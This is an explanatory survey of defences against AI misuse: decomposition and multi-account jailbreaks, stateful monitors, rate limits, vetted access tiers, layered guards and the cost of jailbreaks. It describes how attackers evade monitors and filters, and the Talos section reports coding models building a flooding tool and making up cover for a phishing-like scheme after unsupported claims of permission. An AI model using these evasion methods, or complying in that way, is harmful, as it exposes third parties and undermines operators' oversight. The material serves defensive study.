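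Both systems were built for jailbreaks that escalate over several turns and end in a forbidden answer. Decomposition is harder to spot because it may not end in one. To make sure of this, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) split 253 harmful tasks into an average of six parts and showed each part on its own to three guard models.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on decomposed tasks given to AI agents. Their proposed monitors, which assess the agent's actions rather than the content of the conversation, ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one 95% of the time. But under the study's rules, a monitor could flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, which is far too many for a popular service to block.

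All the monitors also did poorly on timing. Pramod and colleagues gave credit only for a first alarm that came after the agent had committed to something harmful and before it had achieved the attacker's goal, a period that typically lasted ten messages. For an oracle, a late alarm is useless because nobody can take back an answer, and an early one interrupts a conversation in which nothing has gone wrong.

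### Monitors that follow an account

An attacker can avoid all of this by starting a new conversation for each question. The operator then has to look at everything the account has asked.

In the 2025 benchmark, a guard model that saw one question at a time ranked questions from harmful projects above harmless ones only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did so 71% of the time for jailbreak prompts. Training the guard on examples of the same attacks raised these rates to 76% for questions from harmful projects and 89% for jailbreak prompts. The test was hard because the harmless questions also came from splitting up biology questions, ones that leading models are willing to answer.

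Brown and colleagues first tried a monitor that reads an account's most recent questions. It did well when half the questions were harmful, but failed when the attacker asked many innocent ones in between, because the suspicious ones were then no longer among the most recent. Their improved version keeps the 30 most suspicious questions the account has ever asked and has a language model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, it ranked harmful users above harmless ones 86% of the time, compared with 71% when questions were judged singly. With a small fine-tuned guard model, the figure rose only from 76% to 79%.

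Innocent questions still increased the number of false alarms. Even a harmless user with a history of 400 questions will have 30 that look worse than the rest, and a biologist's 30 may look quite bad.

### Questions spread over many accounts

Attackers can also use more than one account. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to help attack about thirty targets. The group's software split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent, and Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

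Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for such cases. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system places the request in a cluster with similar requests from other accounts.
3. If the request looks suspicious, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious requests, the system gathers the worst of them.
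4. A language model reads these together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

Most requests never reach the last step, so the monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic. When the traffic contained 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations and caught 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for an ordinary monitor with the same false-alarm rate. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4% to 3.1%.

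The advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and real services have far more of it than either test. In a stream of 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones, wrongly refusing 1.47% of the harmless ones means about 400 mistaken refusals. Brown and colleagues say that the monitor helps but does not solve the problem. When six people attacked it for two months, it also unexpectedly caught many of their ordinary jailbreaks, because they reused variants of the same prompt across accounts.

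In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the operator knows nothing about who sends each request. They trained a small model to place the fragments of one harmful aim close together, even when the fragments have no obvious connection. The system blocks a new request if it lands near an earlier one. A second model recognises near-copies of earlier requests and repeats the earlier decision, so the system doesn't block harmless questions just because many people ask them. In their tests, TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of harmful aims and blocked under 0.2% of harmless requests. On average it stepped in at the second or third fragment.

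### Why an operator cannot see who combines the answers

Four months later, Bowen Sun, who led that work, also led a much more pessimistic study, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It begins with three requests from three accounts that the operator cannot connect. The accounts could belong to three strangers or to one attacker who combines the answers. The operator sees exactly the same thing in both cases, so any defence must behave the same way in both. A better classifier doesn't help, because the operator still can't tell whether the answers all go to one person.

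An operator can still stop the attack by blocking one necessary piece, at the expense of honest users who want the same piece. Suppose nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's requests from theirs, and the attacker gets one try at each piece. The lowest success rate that any defence can achieve for the attack it stops least often is then

max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*),

where *B* is the average number of honest requests that the defence blocks. To find *D*, take the piece of each harmful task that the fewest honest users request, and add up those requests over all the tasks.

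For example, a single harmful task might require three pieces of information, which 10, 40 and 50 honest users also request. Blocking the first piece for everyone stops the attack but turns away 10 honest users. If the operator is willing to turn away only one honest user on average, it can block that piece one time in ten, and the attack succeeds 90% of the time.

It is much easier to stop attacks without blocking honest users if those users return through accounts the operator recognises and attackers always use new ones. On a test set of 91 programming tasks, stopping every attack under these conditions meant blocking about 0.8% of the honest requests for the same pieces, compared with 17.5% when honest users also arrived through new accounts.

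Retries remove most of this advantage. If each of three pieces has a 50% chance of getting through on each try, an attacker who tries each piece once succeeds 12.5% of the time, and one who tries each piece up to five times succeeds 91% of the time. In the favourable case above, two tries per piece raised the attacker's success rate from zero to 37%, and sixteen raised it to 92%.

Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies, including one with no defence. They allowed each to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The best policy within those limits was a monitor that keeps a running summary, and the attacker still succeeded 97.6% of the time. TwinGate blocked nothing at the threshold chosen for it.

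A policy given perfect information about what each request was for did not solve the problem either. When it kept one record for all accounts, it stopped every attack but also blocked 22% of the honest requests for the same pieces, because unrelated users asking for different pieces looked like one attacker. When it kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no honest requests but stopped no attacks.

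These results depend heavily on the 1% limit, which applies to a narrow group of honest requests. If those requests made up one in a thousand of all requests, blocking 22% of them would affect 0.022% of traffic, less than half the share that Anthropic's classifiers refuse. An operator might accept that to prevent a catastrophe. But the true share is unknown and would grow with the number of harmful tasks on the operator's list. The study also used artificial traffic because no public data show who combines answers from different accounts. To do better within the limits, an operator needs either information from outside the requests, such as a reliable way to link accounts, or a way to make new accounts and repeated tries expensive.

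### Several models

Even an operator that could link every account would see only its own traffic. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied attackers who divide a task between models. These attackers give the difficult but harmless parts to a strong, well-guarded model and the easy but harmful parts to a weak model with poor safeguards. The combination produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone.

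The strong model may behave as intended throughout. Its operator sees a few hard technical questions of the kind engineers ask every day, and if the weak model runs on the attacker's own computer, only the attacker sees the rest of the work. The weak model doesn't have to be very capable. In the 2025 benchmark, a weak model with 7 billion parameters wrote the questions for GPT-5 and combined the answers.

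## Restricting who may ask and how often

Operators can also make it harder to open new accounts and try repeatedly. They can limit how many questions each account asks, ban accounts that keep triggering safeguards, look for series of near-identical questions, and check who users are before giving them access to sensitive capabilities.

### Rate limits and bans

A rate limit caps the number of questions an account can ask in a given time. It works if an attacker needs many attempts and can't easily get more accounts. The paid attackers who tested Anthropic's older classifiers needed about 53,000 queries for each high-risk vulnerability they found. One account limited to 100 questions a day would take almost a year and a half to send that many, but 100 accounts would take less than six days.

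The effectiveness of bans also depends on how much new accounts cost. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a hypothetical developer responds to repeated suspicious requests by suspending the account, then warning the user, then banning the account. An attacker who triggers 100 bans would spend $10 on replacement accounts if each cost ten cents, and $5,000 if each cost $50.

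Neither measure does much against somebody who already has a working jailbreak. Finding it may have taken thousands of attempts, but a person who copies it from a website needs only a few. The developer in the example therefore pays people to report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if they sell for less than a novice might spend. It then trains the model and its classifiers on the jailbreaks it has collected.

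### Detecting repeated probing

An operator can look for questions that are too similar to one another instead of counting questions. This idea comes from image recognition, where an adversarial example is a picture that a classifier mislabels because of a change people barely notice. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier can find such a change by submitting thousands of slightly different versions of a picture and watching how the labels change. The operator can detect this attack by comparing the pictures submitted, but not by examining any one of them alone.

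Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that keeps a history of each account's recent pictures. A neural network converts every picture into 256 numbers, and similar pictures get similar numbers. For each new picture *x*, the detector calculates

*D*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*x_i*)‖,

where *E*(*x*) is the picture's list of numbers and the sum runs over the *k* most similar pictures in the history. Chen and colleagues set *k* to 50. If *D* falls below a threshold, the system cancels the account. They chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

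One standard attack always succeeded, but it took an average of 14,720 queries and set off the detector 288 times. The attacker would have used up nearly 300 accounts to alter one picture. An ordinary rate limit would have helped far less, because Google's image service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute at the time, enough to finish the attack in about eight minutes.

Chen and colleagues then attacked their own defence by disguising each picture before submitting it. The best of these adaptive attacks succeeded 76% of the time and set off the detector 97 times on average. An attacker could escape detection by waiting for the system to delete its stored pictures, but if it kept them for 100 hours, 97 waits would take more than a year.

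If accounts are easy to get, an attacker can open many of them. Later designs, including *Blacklight* (2020), therefore keep one query history for all accounts and reject suspicious pictures instead of banning users. None of the attacks that existed at the time got past *Blacklight*.

But each rejection gives the attacker information about how the system measures similarity. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, designed attacks that use early rejections to learn how different the pictures have to be, and then stay just outside the limit. Success rates rose from almost 0% to almost 100% against four defences, including *Blacklight* and the 2019 detector. Chen and colleagues had calculated that each cancelled account would reveal about 5.6 bits, and expected an attacker to need thousands of accounts to reconstruct the similarity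 measure. But the later attacks needed only a rough idea of the limit.

Comparing pairs of queries also causes false alarms because, according to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), harmless queries are sometimes very similar. With language models this should happen constantly, since a company's software may send the same template thousands of times with a different customer's name in it. But attackers can reword a request completely without changing what they are asking for, which is much harder to do with a picture.

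The clustering monitor that Brown and colleagues built for distributed attacks caught many jailbreaks because some attackers reuse their wording. A more careful group is harder to find. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested monitors against 50 coordinated accounts that collected a language model's answers in order to copy it. Monitors that checked one account at a time caught nothing. A detector that looked across accounts caught coordinated mathematics questions 79% to 94% of the time, but it detected an unusual concentration of topics rather than copying. Its detection rate fell from 85% to between 21% and 24% when every account mixed in ordinary prompts. It also fell from 100% to zero as the group's share of all accounts shrank from 20% to 0.5%.

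### Why blocked attempts are evidence

If an operator refuses a question but keeps no record of it, the attacker can try again without consequence. Attackers usually fail before they succeed, so a log of failed attempts can warn the operator before the system gives a harmful answer.

Two blocked questions in a row are much stronger evidence than one that an account belongs to an attacker. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and the safeguards block half of an attacker's questions but only 0.05% of other users' questions. If they block an account's first question, the probability that it belongs to an attacker rises from 0.01% to about 9%. If they also block the second, it rises to 99%.

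The calculation overestimates the probability of an attack when a user's legitimate work triggers the safeguards. If the same system blocks 20% of a virologist's questions, two blocks in a row raise the probability of an attack only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,600. An operator who treated virologists like everyone else would ban many of them. A sensible rule for bans therefore has to account for the user's occupation, or at least what they normally ask about.

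Operators can learn from blocked attempts only if they keep records of them. Anthropic stores conversations with its Fable models for 30 days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says this policy has real downsides with customers but lets it study and stop jailbreaks. The safety case also describes training on jailbreaks that the output classifiers catch.

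Chen and colleagues suggested waiting for a random number of further queries before banning an account, so that the attacker can't tell which query led to the ban. This suits image classifiers, where one more label does little harm. A question-answering system would have to keep blocking dangerous answers during the delay, and the attacker would learn something from every block.

### Attackers who claimed to have permission

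Rate limits and probing detectors are useful only against attackers who need many attempts. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 report from the security company Cisco Talos, suggests that many do not. Talos collected the prompt logs that AI coding tools had left on machines used by criminals and other hackers. Most of the time, the user said they were allowed to do something, and the model complied. Users often succeeded by claiming to own the equipment, or by describing the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery in the logs.

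One person asked for software to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test the defences of their own home network. The model asked some questions about the target and then built the software. It began to object only when the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, by which time the basic software was working. In another case, a model called a bulk-email scheme "phishing-adjacent". It reversed its judgement after the user claimed that the addresses belonged to some 50 million former members of their own site, and it made up an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies' customers.

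These logs come from people who carelessly left them behind, and Talos does not report how many requests the models refused, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. They also cover several products, whose safeguards may have been very different. Still, a person who gets help after one unsupported claim never makes the long series of attempts that a probing detector looks for. The obvious remedy is to require proof of the claim.

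### Vetted access

An operator who knows who is asking can also give different users different advice, and the theorem of Mattsson and colleagues applies only to advice that is the same for everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI now relax their cybersecurity safeguards for users who pass a check. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, and OpenAI's help pages for its programme, Daybreak.

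| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individual access covers one person |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | The most severe attack techniques | 25 users; review involves the US government |
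| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Newest models keep their standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | The strongest cyber model needs separate approval |

For Defense Access, individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give a registration number and describe their security work. Red Team Access has stricter requirements. A testing firm might show an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability, and it must attest that it runs background checks and that its staff use devices it controls. Even the highest tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and any request that states a malicious purpose.

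Many of the conditions are meant to secure the account rather than to check that its owner is honest. OpenAI requires individuals to sign in with a physical security key. Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived access keys, even for its lowest tier, from December 15, 2026. These rules make sense because a thief who took over a vetted account would get everything the vetting was meant to keep from strangers.

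According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest restricted and public versions still share one underlying model, but vetted users get fewer safeguards. Biologists can apply through a separate life sciences programme.

Both companies also want to keep records of what vetted users do, so vetting doesn't replace monitoring. Anthropic retains data from everyone in its cyber programme except organisations that already have an exemption, and the default period on Mythos models is 30 days. By default, OpenAI does not let Daybreak users opt out of storage. A record tied to a real name deters misuse more than one tied to a throwaway email address.

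#### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations whose software would be disastrous to lose. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

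This test differs from an identity check because it weighs the benefit of answering. A water company's staff may be no more honest than anyone else, but helping them does much more good, so the operator can accept more risk.

In August, Anthropic began offering the results of Claude Mythos 5's work without access to the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can prompt the model directly. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product, and of partners' tools, submit code and get back a list of flaws or a suggested patch, but cannot ask for an exploit. This restricts the questions as well as the answers, so the operator can serve people it knows little about. A list of flaws could still help someone who submitted another party's code, which is presumably why the scanner is meant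 only for code that customers own.

#### What vetting cannot establish

Vetting rests on the assumption that identity predicts intent. It probably does to some extent, since a firm with a ten-year record of authorised testing has more to lose than an anonymous account, and investigators can find its staff. But a passport doesn't show what its holder intends, and the scientists in the five cases that Gounder described would have had real credentials. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work alongside other safeguards.

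Identity checks make bans more reliable. Most people have only one or two passports, so somebody who loses a verified account can't open a hundred more. This benefit doesn't depend on predicting anyone's intentions, but the checks can fail. OpenAI, for example, had to remove access from some individual Daybreak accounts after a technical error in its verification process.

### Privacy, delay and fairness

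To verify their identity, users must trust the company with sensitive documents. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the process makes a template of the user's facial geometry to compare with their ID. An outside firm, Persona, runs the checks, and one of its investors, Founders Fund, also has a stake in Anthropic. Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but reversed the decision after users objected.

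Anthropic replies in *Identity verification on Claude* that Persona holds the images under a contract limiting their use, that neither the ID nor the selfie is used to train models, and that it shares the data with nobody else unless the law requires it. These promises cover how the companies intend to use the data, so they are less reassuring about theft from Persona or a government demand. Anthropic is also developing a system that would keep the stored conversations in the customer's own cloud storage and run automated checks there, but it is not yet generally available.

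Delay matters most in emergencies. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* says that refusals delayed Hugging Face's response to its break-in. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has made Red Team reviews slower. Even two days is a long wait during an attack, so security teams have to apply before they need access. Applying early can avoid most of the problem, although both companies warn that approved users will still meet some refusals.

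In *Sorry, I can't help with that*, Talos argues that each organisation should choose its own guardrails and be able to lift some of them temporarily when somebody with authority approves. This would help a hospital's security team, but it would also help a criminal organisation unless the model's operator first checked who each organisation was.

The fairness objection is that private companies now decide who gets the best protection. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power in a field where the advantage used to come from talent, data and infrastructure. Individuals cannot apply for either company's offensive tier, and OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. The companies have partly addressed the objection. Individual researchers can apply for the lower tiers, and a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation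 can qualify for Red Team Access if it is at least a year old, has two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools, far more than it has let into Glasswing.

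Governments can impose cruder rules, such as barring users by nationality. Such a rule is easy to write, but nationality is a poor guide to how someone will use a tool that finds security vulnerabilities. The US export controls of June 2026 barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The administration was reportedly worried about Chinese access to the technology. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the restriction, which they said would weaken the country's defences.

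### Models that anyone can download

These defences work only if the attacker goes through the operator, so none of them stops somebody who has downloaded a model's weights. The operator can't ban that person or limit their questions, and if the model refuses, they can look for a copy that someone else has retrained not to refuse. Talos saw one attacker switch to an uncensored version after a model refused, and that version completed the task.

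Access controls therefore protect only the abilities that downloadable models lack. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June 2026, it predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The forecast covers AI companies in general, so downloadable models could take longer to catch up.

A delay of a few months is still worthwhile if defenders use it to fix flaws, because no model can exploit a flaw once it is fixed everywhere. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching what the models find.

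## Combining defences and measuring what they withstand

Operators of closed models rarely rely on a single defence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's mix of model training, sandboxing, blocking and monitoring as "defense in depth", a security term for using several barriers so that one failure is not a disaster. An extra barrier helps only if it stops attacks that the others miss.

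### When layers add up

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks, and the system blocks an exchange if either check objects. If their errors are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of attacks get past both. More generally, if each check misses a share *m* of attacks and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share that gets past both is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If each check misses 10% of adversarial questions (*m* = 0.1) and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the two checks together miss 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, they miss 10%, so the second check adds nothing.

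Errors are correlated when some attacks are hard for every check. Suppose a system uses two checks, and nine attacks in ten are plain questions that both always catch, while the tenth is in a cipher that neither can decode. Each check misses 10% of attacks, and combining them still misses 10%. An attacker who discovers this will send only questions in cipher and always get through. A correlation measured on one mix of attacks may therefore be much too low for the mix a real attacker chooses.

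Mistaken blocks also add up. If each check blocks 1% of harmless questions, independently of the other, the two together block about 2%. Blocking only when both checks flag a question would cut mistaken blocks to 0.01%, but it would let 19% of attacks through. Anthropic's cascade is closer to this second arrangement, because its second stage cannot catch an attack that the probe missed.

Designers can make layers less likely to share errors by giving each one different information. Timm and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI recommend that developers monitor a model's hidden reasoning and internal activations as well as the questions and answers. For example, a filter may not recognise a harmful answer written in code, but the model may have planned that answer in plain words in its hidden reasoning.

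### What combinations achieved in tests

In September 2026, two researchers at the National University of Singapore published *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, which they believe is the first systematic study of such combinations. It covers 19 attacks and 15 defences at three stages: guards that screen the question, methods that alter the question, and guards that screen the answer together with the question. The researchers used 100 harmful requests, gave each attack between 5 and 80 tries depending on its type, and counted a request as answered if any try worked. They first dropped the defences that most damaged ordinary answers, then tested the rest against five strong attacks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

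The results allow a rough check of whether the defences' errors are independent. Llama Guard alone cut the attacks' success by 67.0%, leaving 33.0% of it, and WildGuard alone cut it by 70.8%, leaving 29.2%. If their errors were independent, using both would leave about 10%. The table compares such estimates with the measured results. The estimate in the last row is based on the results for the two pairs.

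| Combination | Success remaining if errors were independent | Success remaining in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter and PromptGuard on the question | 37% | 30% |
| PromptGuard and WildGuard on the question | 9% | 13% |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard on the answer | 10% | 16% |
| PromptGuard and a larger guard on the question, then Llama Guard and WildGuard on the answer | 3% | 5% |

When trained guard models were combined, attacks succeeded roughly one and a half to two times as often as they would have if the models' errors were independent. This is unsurprising, since such models learn from similar examples. Adding the perplexity filter helped more than it would have if its errors were independent. On its own it cut attack success by only 19%, but most of the attacks it caught must have been ones that PromptGuard missed, presumably because it measures how odd a text looks rather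 than what it means. A weak filter can therefore be worth adding if its mistakes differ from those of the other defences. These estimates are rough because each result is an average over five attacks and two models.

Adding more guards of the same kind brought smaller gains. Going from two guards on the answer to four reduced the remaining attack success from 16% to 12%. Single methods of altering the question did little by themselves, cutting attack success by 2% to 18%. Two of these methods together cut it by 22% or 31%, depending on the order in which they were applied.

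For operators who care most about security, the researchers recommend two guards on the question, a reminder to the model to behave safely, and three guards on the answer. This combination cut attack success by 97.4%, but its guards have 43 billion parameters in total and added about two seconds to the average response. A pair of question guards with 7 billion parameters cut attack success by 86.7% with no noticeable delay. On two newer small models and a mostly new set of harmful requests, the large combination cut attack success by 96% to 100% and the small one by 85% to 90%. The large one also blocked about 8% of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 1.2% for the small one.

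The researchers chose the five attacks for their success against undefended models, so the study does not measure how well the layers hold against attacks designed to beat them. It also leaves out the strongest commercial models, on which the attacks almost never worked in pilot runs. Ian McKenzie and colleagues used an attack called STACK to show that an attacker can overcome the layers of a safeguard system one at a time.

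### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

A fixed test replays a list of known attacks. The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses widely known attacks and reports a "resilience gap", the difference they make to a system's safety score. Artificial Analysis also includes common attack techniques in its safety index. It tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models on its own machines without added classifiers, because an attacker would encounter them this way.

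Tests that use a public list of attacks are easy to run and repeat, and they allow fair comparisons between systems. However, developers can patch their systems against the listed attacks, while an adaptive attacker can use others.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks to re-test 12 published defences. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes a prompt, tries it on the defended system, scores how close it came to success, and uses the score to propose a better one. For some defences, they also gave the attacking model the part of the original paper that explains the defence.

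Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and circuit breakers, protect against jailbreaks by a system's own user. The other ten protect against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in text that someone else's AI system will read. An oracle's operator is mainly concerned with jailbreaks, but researchers had tested defences against both kinds of attack in much the same way.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the best automated attack |
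|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupt the model's internal representation of harmful content | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
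| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the system twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. Against the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, the reported rate was as low as 1% for spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Data Sentinel was also reported to miss almost no attacks in fixed tests. All four defences were almost useless against adaptive attacks.

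The new figures are a worst case in some respects. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power it would take. To attack RPO and circuit breakers, their program used the probabilities that the model gave to harmful text, which an operator can hide from customers. It also received the detectors' confidence scores, which real users would not normally see.

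People succeeded with less information, as they were not told which defences they faced, if any. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges, each of which involved prompt injection. On a selection of scenarios that both groups attacked, the search program succeeded in 69% and the people, taken together, in all of them.

A low success rate in a published study is therefore only a lower bound on what attackers can do, and they may succeed much more often. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences reporting near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. They argue that no experiment can prove a defence is robust, and that researchers can only try hard to break it and fail. Many of the results for input filters, and all of those from *CASCADE*, are weaker evidence because the attacks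 did not adapt to the defence.

The defences still have some value, since many attackers are lazy or unskilled, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors stop some of them. A high success rate also does not always reflect real harm. In one of their experiments, the program learned to earn a high score by repeating a phrase many times, and that score did not reflect how well the defence worked, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

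### Robustness as a price

If a determined attacker can break almost any defence, it is more useful to measure how much effort that takes. Safes have long been rated similarly, by how many minutes they withstand a burglar with certain tools. An operator can then compare the effort needed to break a system with what an attacker could gain, or with the effort needed to get the same help elsewhere.

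In July 2026, Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. A program put together 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker chose another 500. They tested the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. At their 75% threshold, a combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain.

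Running every combination on every request would have been expensive, so they first tried each one on eight requests per domain and went on only with those that worked on at least half. They assume that a sensible attacker would do much the same. Leaving aside a correction for near-duplicates, the attacker's expected cost is then

price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried before one works.

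Suppose a query costs two cents, and the attacker first tests each combination on eight requests. One in ten passes, and the attacker tries each of those on 95 more requests to be confident that it works reliably. The average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per combination, or 35 cents. If one combination in 200 is a universal jailbreak, the attacker can expect to spend about $70 to find one.

The headline figures come from a simpler sum, the total spent on random combinations for each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found:

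| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The difference between the two pairs of models is far too large to be due to chance. Experience also helped the attacker, since 77% of the combinations the expert chose worked on Grok 4.5, compared with about 6% of the random ones. Someone with the expert's knowledge would therefore usually need only one or two tries.

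Newer models were not always safer. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable in the other four domains.

#### How firm the prices are

The exact prices depend on the method. With the fuller calculation, which also accounts for jailbreaks that are minor variations on one idea, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

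The ranking of domains by jailbreak cost is less stable. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says a jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 costs $24 and calls this the model's weakest domain. In the fuller calculation, jailbreaks for cyberattacks cost the most of the four domains in which Grok failed. The announcement also says the $58 attack works in every domain, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak for biology on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the less protected models seem to have stronger safeguards for biology than for other weapons.

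The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, and the true cost could be far higher. If someone tries 1,000 random combinations and none works, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work. Timm and colleagues converted this kind of limit into dollars. The lower bound is the same for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5's biology safeguards, which reflects the size of the test and does not show that the three are equally strong.

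It could also be lower for an attacker who uses other methods. The test deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which Timm and colleagues consider particularly effective against the best-defended models. Nasr and colleagues warn about this kind of gap, and the leaderboard's makers acknowledge it, calling their standard a minimum that a model can meet without being secure. Failing the standard is stronger evidence than meeting it, because failure means that known attacks work on the model and that other developers already use defences against them.

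The prices leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's software, which would be more than $58, because the calculation assumes the attacker already has it. But the automatic graders probably undercounted the jailbreaks in the table, and a higher count would lower the price of each one. In a sample that people checked, the graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted only about 2% of the failures as successes. Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, and a jailbreak can make a model less accurate.

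If one model refuses a request, an attacker can try another model, so Claude Fable 5's safeguards matter most for tasks that Grok 4.5 cannot do equally well.

### From one attempt to many

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has figures for newer models. Its tests use private sets of jailbreaks, some of them a single prompt and others spread over several turns, and report the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards. These are the results for three models released in November 2026:

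| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For GPT-6.2 Astra and chemical weapons, 100 attempts would give

1 − 0.986^100 ≈ 76%.

The same calculation gives 99.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Halving GPT-6.2 Astra's rate to 0.7% would still leave a 50% chance of at least one success.

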